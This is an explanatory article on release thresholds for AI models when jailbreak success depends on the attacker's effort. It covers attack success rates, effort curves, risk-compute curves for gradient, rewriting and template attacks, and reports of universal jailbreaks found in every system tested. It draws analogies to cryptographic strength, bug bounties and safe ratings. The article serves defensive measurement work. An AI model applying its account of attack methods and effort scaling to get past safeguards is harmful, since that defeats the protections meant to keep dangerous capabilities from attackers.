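# Setting release thresholds for AI models when attack success depends on the attacker's effort

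## What does it mean for misuse risk to depend on an attacker's effort?

Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, for example to break into computer systems or to get help with a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models try to lower this risk with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Safeguards rarely make misuse impossible, but they make it require time, money and skill, so an attacker who puts in more effort is more likely to get past them. This makes it harder to write a release rule, which is a stated condition that a model and its safeguards must meet before the developer deploys the model. A rule with a single pass mark needs a single number to compare with it, but misuse risk has a different value for each level of effort.

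### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Many abilities of AI models can be used for good or harm. A model that helps a chemist develop a medicine may also help a terrorist develop a toxin. The developer of such a model can withhold it, restrict it to trusted users, or release it widely and rely on safeguards. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic combined the last two options with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and released Fable 5, which has much stronger ones, to the public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic said at the launch that Fable 5's abilities could do serious damage in the wrong hands without safeguards. In this kind of release, safeguards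 are the main barrier to an ordinary user getting access to the dangerous abilities.

Safeguards have to stop real attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to get past AI models' safeguards, and that Russian cybercriminals have already gotten past them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes three kinds of safeguard in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. The system safeguards most relevant here are refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests,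 and classifiers, which are separate automated systems that scan requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Developers usually combine these with monitoring and account bans, so that an attacker who defeats one measure still faces the others.

The layers of safeguards are separate from each other and from the model's abilities. Before OpenAI released a model in November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of it, which had the same underlying model but different safeguards switched on. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the biological classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while every version with full safeguards refused them all. The classifiers had been blocking requests that the early model itself seldom refused. After SecureBio reported the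 weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a wide safety margin lets fewer harmful ones through. This also blocks some legitimate users' ordinary work, which limits how strict a developer can make its classifiers.

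A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity, though the cut-off for "most" varies between studies. A universal jailbreak is much more useful to an attacker with a long project, who would otherwise have to find a new jailbreak for each step.

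AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated in December 2025 that AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but the effort required varied enormously. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique to one model. Jailbreaking another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. A test that only checked whether a universal jailbreak exists would give both models the same result. Anthropic also describes Fable 5's robustness in terms of effort. It thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, but says that its classifiers make successful ones require a great deal of effort.

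### Why one success rate is incomplete

The standard measure of how well safeguards work is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of attack attempts, that get a harmful answer under stated conditions. Testers send the model a set of harmful requests using some method of attack. A judge, often another AI model, marks each answer 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and the rate is the average of these marks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ASR@1 for the rate when the attacker tries each request once, and ASR@N for the rate when the attacker may try each request N times and needs only one success.

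The attack success rate depends on the query budget N, but people often quote the rate without it. Even when N is stated, the rate doesn't show how quickly the successes came. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, a success counts the same whether it took one query or the whole budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth request. With a budget of ten queries, both score 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

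A little arithmetic shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent, so that earlier failures neither help nor hinder later ones. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Take a model X that gives way on 10% of attempts and a model Y that gives way on 0.1%. The chance that an attacker gets through at least once is then:

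| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (p = 10%) | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Y (p = 0.1%) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An attacker is a hundred times as likely to succeed against X as against Y with one attempt, but only about 1.6 times as likely with 1,000. Someone who saw only the 1,000-attempt column would underestimate how much safer Y is against a casual attacker, who tries a few times and gives up. The one-attempt column alone would make Y look nearly safe, even though an attacker with a script that sends a thousand prompts has a better than even chance of succeeding against it.

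Real attempts are not independent in this way, partly because some requests are much easier to get answered than others, and measured curves can rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The curves for two attacks can also cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. When Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini, the method with the lower success rate at one attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts.

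Current public figures also do not show how risk changes with more attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the chance that safeguards against biological misuse break within one attempt. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as of December 2026, the figure is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are clearly labelled and allow a fair comparison for a single attempt, but they are not enough to work out the success rate within a hundred attempts. A figure of 2.9% could mean that every request has a 2.9% chance of success on each independent attempt, in which case about 95% of requests would succeed within a hundred attempts. It could also mean that 2.9% of requests always work and the rest never do, in which case the success rate within a hundred attempts would still be 2.9%.

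Before releasing the first Astra model, OpenAI reported a refusal rate with even less detail about how it was measured. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. This is a real improvement on a fixed set of tests, but OpenAI did not say how many tries each request got or how much work had gone into the jailbreaks, so readers cannot infer from the figure how much effort an attacker would need.

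An attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or attackers. In Gray Swan's totals for red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, about 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 red teamers (26%) broke a model at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, so even a low success rate per attempt could produce many breaks. The other 74% never broke a model, which suggests that persistence, skill or both varied widely among the red teamers.

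### The effort curve

An effort curve shows how the probability of getting past the safeguards changes with the attacker budget, which a single success rate cannot show. The attacker budget is the attempts, hours, computation or money an attacker can use on the task. In the example above, each row of the table gives four points on one model's curve. For a given attacker, the curve never falls as the budget grows, because the attacker does not have to use all of it.

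There are two ways to measure misuse risk when it depends on the attacker's effort. One is to fix the attacker's budget and measure the probability of success, as an attack success rate does. The other is to fix a probability and measure the budget needed to reach it. For a 50% chance of success, an attacker needs 7 attempts against model X and 693 against model Y. This ratio stays at about 100 for any target probability that takes a reasonably large number of attempts to reach, while the gap in success rates closes as both approach 100%. Ehghaghi and colleagues use a measure of the second type, the average computation an attack needs before it succeeds on half of the requests.

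How much effort an attack appears to take depends on the unit used to measure it. Attempts are easy to count, but Ehghaghi and colleagues stress that the computation behind different kinds of attack can differ by orders of magnitude, so equal numbers of attempts may represent very different amounts of effort. AISI uses hours of expert work, which capture the labour of inventing a new jailbreak but depend heavily on who the expert is. Money puts different inputs on one scale. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak as the price per attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks tried before one works, times the attempts spent on each candidate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

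A curve also depends on the attacker and the goal. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, so the novice's curve would lie well below the experts' at the same number of hours. A curve for getting one harmful answer will rise sooner than a curve for finding a universal jailbreak. A point on an effort curve means little unless whoever quotes it also says whose effort it was and what counted as success.

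Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should give up on perfect robustness and try to make attacks require enough effort to deter realistic attackers. Whether that suffices depends on how much effort those attackers would put in before giving up. Seven hours of expert work might deter a curious teenager but would hardly trouble a well-funded group.

### What a threshold can limit

Thresholds for releasing AI models can be based on what the model can do, how hard its safeguards are to bypass, or how much harm is expected. Public discussions often conflate these three kinds of threshold, but only some of them involve the effort curve.

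A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, judged that Astra had reached the level it calls "Critical" in cybersecurity, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. Such a threshold concerns what the model could do for someone with nothing holding them back, so it does not take the attacker's effort into account.

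*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Harm also depends on how many malicious people would use the model, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. More capable models also don't tend to have stronger safeguards. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, it found almost no correlation (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). So a highly capable model with strong safeguards may well be less dangerous to release than a less capable one with poor safeguards.

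A safeguard threshold sets how hard the safeguards must be to bypass. For example, a developer might require that a skilled red team find no universal jailbreak for biology within 100 hours. This requirement covers one point on one effort curve, and it is incomplete until it specifies the attacker. AISI advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they have in mind, and what they assume about those actors. The weakness of a safeguard threshold is that a figure like 100 hours does not indicate how much harm could result. It could be far more than necessary for a model that adds little to what an attacker can already do, and far too little for one that could help kill thousands of people.

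A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Checking a model against such a rule would require its effort curve and its uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm from having the model. It would also require an estimate of how many people would attempt the harm and how much effort each would spend.

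Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern what society cares about and allow cyber and biological risks to be held to the same standard. But they think risk estimates are too unreliable to decide releases on their own. In 2024 they recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This approach determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, but how strong those safeguards must be still depends on the effort curve.

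Whether a model passes a release rule can depend on how many attempts the rule assumes, as models X and Y show. Suppose the rule allows at most a 1% chance of a successful attack. At one attempt, Y passes easily and X fails. Y still passes at ten attempts but fails at eleven, and at 1,000 its risk is about sixty times the limit. A rule that assumed unlimited effort would probably bar every capable model, since AISI has found a way into every system it tested. A rule that assumed one attempt would not account for attackers who try again. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which attackers it should stop and how much effort to assume, because an amount of effort that few casual users would exceed may be trivial for a criminal group.

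## How does computer security measure the cost of breaking a system?

Computer security researchers have described protection by the effort needed to defeat it since at least the 1970s. This effort is called the work factor and is often counted in computer operations. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to compare the work factor with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing at a keyboard would need weeks to try them all, while a computer that tries a million per second would need less than half a second.

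Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that this kind of calculation isn't possible for many protections, because attackers defeat them by finding a mistake rather than by trying every possibility. The calculation works best in cryptography and much less well for ordinary software. Safeguards on AI models are closer to software in this respect.

### Bits of security

Cryptographers state the work factor in bits. A system has a security strength of n bits if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. For a good cipher with an n-bit key, the best known attack is usually to try keys one by one. An attacker who tries B of the 2^n possible keys finds the right one with probability B/2^n. The effort curve is therefore a straight line that the designer can draw in advance from n alone. Nobody has a formula like this for jailbreaks, so testers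 have to measure the curve.

Bits can be converted into time and money once the attacker's equipment is specified. Suppose an attacker rents a million machines at $1 an hour each, and each machine performs a trillion operations per second. Together they perform 10^18 operations per second, and each dollar buys 3.6 × 10^15 operations. The full search then takes:

| Strength | Operations | Time | Cost |
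|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 18 seconds | $5,100 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days | $340 million |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10^33 | 165 million years | $1.4 × 10^18 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 trillion years | $9.5 × 10^22 |

On average, the attacker finds the key after trying half the possible keys. The equipment in this example is hypothetical, but even a thousandfold error in its speed would change the results by only about ten bits. Searching for a 128-bit key would still be hopeless if the estimate were that far off. Estimates of the cost of a jailbreak have no such margin, because a thousandfold error could be the difference between a hobbyist's budget and a government's.

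A long key does not always mean high strength. RSA, a widely used public-key system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, which can be done much faster than by trying every possibility. According to *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), an RSA key needs at least 2,048 bits to provide 112 bits of security and at least 3,072 to provide 128. Elliptic-curve systems, the other common type of public-key cryptography, provide about one bit of security for every two bits of key.

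A recent factoring record shows how far the market price of an attack can differ from what the attacker pays. In September 2026, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) announced the factors of an 896-bit number from an old public challenge. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs working at once. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the computation would cost about $530,000. But *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used GPUs that were otherwise idle. The extra expense was therefore probably far lower.

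### A minimum strength with an expiry date

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses these estimates to set a minimum strength for federal agencies. Its current guidance, which Barker and Roginsky's draft would revise, requires agencies to protect data with a strength of at least 112 bits. The owner of the data decides whether its sensitivity calls for more. The minimum used to be lower. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) notes that NIST no longer considers 80 bits adequate, which rules out 1,024-bit RSA keys.

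NIST announces increases years ahead. It long planned to raise the minimum to 128 bits on 1 January 2031. The 2024 draft keeps that date for block ciphers, which encrypt data with a shared secret key, and for hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data. It treats public-key systems differently, because a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography even at 128 bits. The draft proposes moving everyone directly to quantum-resistant algorithms, because moving to longer RSA keys first would mean two costly changes instead of one. Under the draft, NIST will still require 128 bits if attacks on 112-bit public-key systems become viable before that move.

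*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's final plan for this change in October 2026. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Under NIST's definitions, people may still use a deprecated algorithm if they accept some risk, but they may not use a disallowed one to protect new data. Federal agencies have earlier milestones, in 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures.

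A rule for AI safeguards might take the same form as NIST's, which specifies a minimum effort, the uses covered, a date when the minimum rises, and a discovery that would make it rise sooner. NIST's rule can be this simple because the margins are so large that NIST does not need to estimate how many attackers there are or what each would spend.

### Schechter's cost to break

Most systems fail through flaws in their software, and no one can count the operations needed to find an unknown flaw. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring the difficulty of breaking a system in money instead. The cost to break a system is the lowest expected cost at which anyone could discover a vulnerability in it and exploit it. This figure describes the cheapest route open to the most efficient attacker, averaged to include the cost of failed attempts. It also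 includes the cost of discovering the flaw, while a strength in bits covers only the computation needed to run a known attack.

Schechter wanted to fix a market failure. Buyers could not tell which of two products was more secure, so developers earned little by improving security. Putting a price on breaking each product would let buyers compare them and work out whether an attack would be worth the cost to the attacker. Schechter suggested that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from an adversary who wants money.

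A footnote adds the condition that the attacker must not be able to spread the cost over ten or more thefts, since ten thefts of $100 would pay for a $1,000 attack. The cost of an attack should therefore be compared with the total value that one break opens up, which can be very large for a popular product. The same problem arises with a universal jailbreak, which an attacker can reuse or share.

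Schechter proposed using public rewards to measure the cost to break a system. If a firm offers $500 for a flaw in a rival's product and someone sells it one, a criminal could have bought the same flaw at that price, so the rival's cost to break is at most $500. To establish a lower limit for its own product, the firm offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have an incentive to find and report it. If reports have stopped at a reward of $1,000, the firm can claim a cost to break of at least $1,000.

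A high fixed reward would make the firm overpay for easy flaws. Schechter therefore suggested starting the reward low and raising it until someone claims it. A tester who has found a flaw would like to wait for a higher reward, but risks another tester reporting the flaw first.

### The rising reward as an auction

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) recognised this scheme as a reverse Dutch auction. In an ordinary Dutch auction, the seller starts with a high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts. Here the only buyer, the software producer, starts with a low price and raises it until a tester agrees to sell a flaw. The price then resets and the next auction begins.

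In Ozment's worked example, the reward starts at $100 and rises by what works out to $1 an hour. After 14 days without a report, the reward is $100 + $24 × 14 = $436, and the producer decides the product is ready for sale. The producer then starts a new series at $250 for security flaws only. After 32 days without a report, it can advertise an unclaimed reward of $1,018. The producer can also estimate the total bill for its budget. If the reward rises by r per hour for t hours, and testers report v flaws at a starting reward of R₀, the total is about rt + vR₀, because the producer pays for each hour's increase at most once.

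The price at which a tester sells a flaw depends on competition as well as on how hard the flaw is to find. Suppose the reward R rises by r each hour, and each hour there is a chance h that someone else reports the flaw first. Waiting another hour gains the tester r but has an expected loss of hR, so the tester should wait until R reaches r/h. With r = $1 and h = 0.5%, that is $200. If half the competitors leave and h falls to 0.25%, the tester should wait until $400, although the flaw is no harder to find. A producer that attracts few testers could therefore see a high price and wrongly conclude that its system is secure.

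Ozment considers getting testers to participate a central difficulty, because they have to learn a product before they can find anything, and most of that effort may earn them nothing. Ozment's remedies include a high first reward to draw testers in, public credit for finders, and a commitment to keep the auction running for a minimum period or until testers have claimed a minimum sum. A trusted third party would hold the money and judge the reports, so that the producer could not avoid paying by falsely calling a flaw a duplicate.

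Other problems are harder to solve. A tester can report a flaw, collect the reward, and sell the flaw to criminals before the producer repairs it. An employee can plant flaws for an outside partner to report. Testers can agree among themselves to hold out for a higher price. As partial remedies, Ozment proposes withholding part of the reward if attackers use a flaw before the repair is ready, and keeping the number of testers secret so that no group can be sure it controls the market.

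Ozment also points out that products often receive a burst of new reports just after release, because customers use them in settings that the testers never tried. An estimate made before release may therefore be too high. The same applies to red teams for AI models, since a few hundred testers can cover only a small part of what millions of users will type.

### Bounties and exploit prices

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which are standing rewards for outsiders who report flaws. In October 2025, Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, for chains of flaws as powerful as those in commercial spyware. It said bonuses could raise the total above $5 million. Brokers also buy flaws, along with working code to exploit them, and resell them mostly to governments. In 2019, the broker Zerodium offered up to $2 million for an attack on an iPhone and $2.5 million for one on an Android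 phone. By 2024, another broker, Crowdfense, was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhones and up to $5 million for Android phones.

These prices suggest that breaking into a modern phone without the owner's help is expensive and has become more so. They also show why a bounty may not set a lower limit on the cost to break. Schechter's argument holds only if the producer outbids criminals and other buyers. Someone who can sell a flaw elsewhere for $6 million has little financial reason to report it for $2 million, so a $2 million bounty could go unclaimed even if people were finding such flaws every month.

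A broker's price is also an imperfect measure of the attacker's cost. It can rise because more governments want to buy, even if flaws are no harder to find. It includes payment for reliable code and for the seller's silence. Advertised prices are maximums, and what brokers actually pay is mostly secret. The finder's cost may be far below the sale price, and some researchers report flaws for free because they enjoy the work or want the reputation. Published dollar costs for jailbreaks avoid some of these problems but leave out the attacker's labour.

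Prices are most informative when compared. If the same brokers pay several times as much for an attack on one product as for a similar attack on another, the first product is probably harder to break. But the comparison does not show whether either product is secure enough for a customer's purpose.

### Safe ratings

Safe makers use an older measure of resistance that specifies both the time and the tools. Under the burglary standard of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, a safe rated TL-15 has a door that withstands 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools and portable power tools. A TL-30 door withstands 30 minutes against a somewhat larger set, including power saws and cutting wheels. TRTL-30 adds cutting torches, and TXTL-60 means 60 minutes against tools, torches and explosives. These times include only the minutes when a tool is working on the safe,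 not when the testers rest or plan, so a burglar may need much longer than the rating suggests.

A safe's burglary rating describes one point on an effort curve. It states the time budget in minutes and the attacker's equipment, and it assumes skilled testers who know how the safe is built. It does not mean that the safe is unbreakable or that a burglar with more time would fail. Some certification schemes for security products also score the attacker's expertise and knowledge.

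Measuring a safe's resistance in minutes is useful because owners can compare it with how long guards take to arrive. If guards arrive within 20 minutes of an alarm, a safe that holds for 30 minutes is probably enough, but one that holds for 15 is not. Delaying an attacker helps less with an AI model if nobody is watching for attacks, because an attacker who fails today can continue tomorrow. If the developer monitors use and bans accounts quickly, a safeguard that takes hours to break may give the developer time to respond.

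### Attackers who are not after money

Comparing $1,000 with $100 works for a thief because the thief's gain is in dollars. It doesn't work for someone who wants revenge, fame or mass death, because such a person may gladly spend more than the attack could bring in. For these attackers, a defender has to compare the cost to break with their willingness to pay, meaning the effort they would spend before giving up, which is much harder to observe than the contents of a safe.

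Even when the average cost to break a system is high, the risk from people who try only once can also be large. Suppose each attempt costs $100 and has a 10% chance of success. An attacker needs ten attempts on average, so the average cost to break the system is $1,000. A thief would leave a $100 prize alone, because each $100 attempt brings in only $10 on average. But someone who wants to cause damage and has only $100 still has a 10% chance. If fifty such people each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%, even though each spent only a tenth of the average cost. A release rule for an AI model therefore cannot rely on the average cost alone.

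### The best known attack and the best possible one

Every figure for the cost of breaking a system depends on which attacks people know about, which is why NIST describes its security strengths as estimates. An unclaimed reward has the same weakness, because it shows only that nobody reported an attack. There may be no attack to find, few people may have looked, or someone may have found one and kept quiet.

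An unclaimed reward can leave considerable doubt about whether a product is secure. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its product has a flaw that someone could find for less than the reward, and a 60% chance that a tester would find and report such a flaw within a year if it exists. After a year without a report, the probability that the flaw exists is (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. This is lower than 50% but far from ruling the flaw out. The result also depends heavily on the 60% estimate, which the firm can only guess.

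According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack in July 2026 that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Experts had missed the attack for two years. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did not expose any users.

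Halving a system's strength in bits reduces the attacker's work to its square root. On the imaginary machines in the table above, a drop from 128 bits to 64 would cut the time to break a system from 11 trillion years to 18 seconds. These are not HAWK's own parameters, but the example shows how a single idea can matter more than decades of faster hardware. The $100,000 was spent on discovering a better attack, an expense that Schechter's cost to break includes but a security strength in bits does not. Before July, no one could have known that this part of the cost was so low.

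Systems already in use have lost security in the same way. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found two ways to cut the cost of attacking these old keys, though not keys of 2,048 bits or more. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly stated that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Because the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, the systems' resistance to the best possible attack had not changed, and earlier estimates of their strength had been too high.

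The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders cannot calculate how much effort an attack now takes. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is affected. Both AI companies plan to move their own systems to NIST's quantum-resistant standards by mid-2027 because these use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

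The estimated security of the replacements also depends on the best known attack. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had released separate research earlier that week that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The company said that the method does not break the standards in practice, but that it was somewhat less confident in them over the long run.

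A later discovery can undo encryption that was adequate when the data's owner first used it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. If a secret must last twenty years, the cost of breaking its encryption must stay high for that long, and an estimate based on today's attacks cannot guarantee that.

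## How is attack success plotted against effort for a language model?

To measure a language model's effort curve, testers attack the model many times, record how much effort each successful attack took, and plot the share of attacks that succeed within each amount of effort. They can rarely make as many attempts as a determined attacker could, so they often have to extrapolate the curve to higher levels of effort.

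### Units of effort

Most studies measure effort in attempts, meaning messages sent to the model under attack. Attempts are easy to log, and they also measure how exposed the attacker is. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* points out that each message gives the developer's monitoring another chance to detect the attack, while computation done elsewhere does not. Detection can make the curve level off below 100%. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of getting the account banned. Even with no limit on messages, the attacker succeeds before being banned only about half the time, and otherwise needs a new account to continue.

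*Beyond Attack Success Rate* proposes a score that allows for this exposure. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of messages after the first and N is the most that the tester allows. An attack that succeeds at once scores 1, and one that uses its whole allowance scores 0.8. The 0.2 is an arbitrary penalty, unconnected to any measured chance of detection. In the published tests, one attack with an allowance of 20 steps lost exactly a fifth of its score on all three models, because the testers ran it to the limit every time. Its adjusted score therefore gave no information about how soon it could have succeeded.

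The number of attempts doesn't measure the work behind each one. One step of a gradient-based attack, which uses the model's internal workings to improve a prompt, may count as a single attempt but involve more than a hundred runs of the model. Attempts must also differ from each other. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that their software had been sending the same prompt to a model with its randomness switched off, so a hundred recorded attempts amounted to one. They fixed the test and recommend checking how many distinct replies the attempts produced.

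A count of attempts also leaves out the labour of someone who thinks for a day and then sends ten messages. A count of expert hours includes that labour but depends on the expert's skill. The *AI Security Leaderboard* gives some idea of how much skill matters. Its testers tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations built by experts. On the two models that were jailbroken, the experts' combinations produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks from half as many candidates.

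A dollar cost can combine labour, computation and access fees, but it covers only the items that were priced. The leaderboard's figure covers the messages in a random search. It excludes the labour of assembling the toolkit and does not account for what an expert could save by not searching at random. The true cost could therefore be higher or lower than the published figure, depending on the attacker.

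Ehghaghi and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A model with P parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up) takes about 2PL operations to process L tokens of text. For 7 billion parameters and 300 tokens, that is about 4.2 trillion operations (4.2 TFLOPs). This unit doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware, and it puts very different attacks on a common scale. Anyone who knows the hardware can convert it into energy, hours or rental cost. The measure leaves out human labour and exposure to monitoring, and outsiders can't calculate it for a commercial model whose size is secret.

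### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues use this unit to draw what they call risk-compute curves. Each trial is an attack on one harmful request, and it ends when the attack succeeds or reaches a limit of λ steps. They define three quantities:

- Empirical risk, R(λ), is the share of trials that succeed within λ steps.
- Average cumulative computation, C(λ), is the computation that each trial used before it ended, averaged over all trials, including the failures.
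- Compute to 50% risk is the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) is at least 50%. If the attack never reaches 50% within the limit, the value is infinite.

The curve plots R(λ) against C(λ) as λ increases. For example, suppose an attack uses 10 TFLOPs per step and is run on four requests. It succeeds on one request at step 1, one at step 2 and one at step 4, but never succeeds on the remaining request.

| Steps allowed | Requests broken | Average computation |
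|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 TFLOPs |
| 2 | 50% | 17.5 TFLOPs |
| 4 | 75% | 27.5 TFLOPs |
| 10 | 75% | 42.5 TFLOPs |

The compute to 50% risk is 17.5 TFLOPs. This is the average per request, which is lower than the average per success. *TRACE* (2026) calculates the expected effort per success by dividing the average effort by the success rate, in whatever unit the testers used. The result here is 35 TFLOPs with two steps allowed, 37 with four and 57 with ten. The increase from 37 to 57 comes entirely from using more compute on a request for which the attack never succeeds, so effort per success means little unless the tester reports when the attacks stopped. *TRACE* also divides the effort per success by the figure for the same model without the defence. A ratio of 10 would mean that the defence made each success take ten times as much effort.

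### What the curves showed

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on two public sets of 200 and 100 harmful requests. They used three attacks. The first is gradient-based, the second has another language model repeatedly rewrite the request, and the third applies ready-made templates and takes little compute. Each attack had at most ten queries per request, and the researchers repeated every test with ten random seeds. The table gives some of their results on the larger set. Each cell shows the compute to 50% risk, followed by the success rate within ten queries.

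| Model | Gradient-based | Rewriting | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 TFLOPs; 99% | 15.5 TFLOPs; 99% | 8.2 TFLOPs; 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 TFLOPs; 73% | 38.9 TFLOPs; 97% | 22.8 TFLOPs; 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | never reached; 36% | 31.3 TFLOPs; 98% | 21.2 TFLOPs; 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 TFLOPs; 67% | 44.8 TFLOPs; 75% | 24.5 TFLOPs; 83% |

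The compute needed to reach 50% success rose about 20-fold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest for the gradient-based attack, but only about 2.8-fold for the template attack. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the larger model's size rather than stronger resistance. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute, and the number of steps needed probably rose by only about a third. An attacker can also use the template attack instead. Schechter's cost to break counts only the cheapest route, so by that measure the larger model was at most about 2.8 times as hard to break.

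The ratios are more reliable than the absolute figures, though they also need care. The published formula includes a judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads about 2,000 tokens to decide whether each attempt worked. By that formula, one call to the judge would take about 32 TFLOPs, which is more than several of the totals in the table. The totals must count the judge in some other way, which matters most for the attacks that use the least compute.

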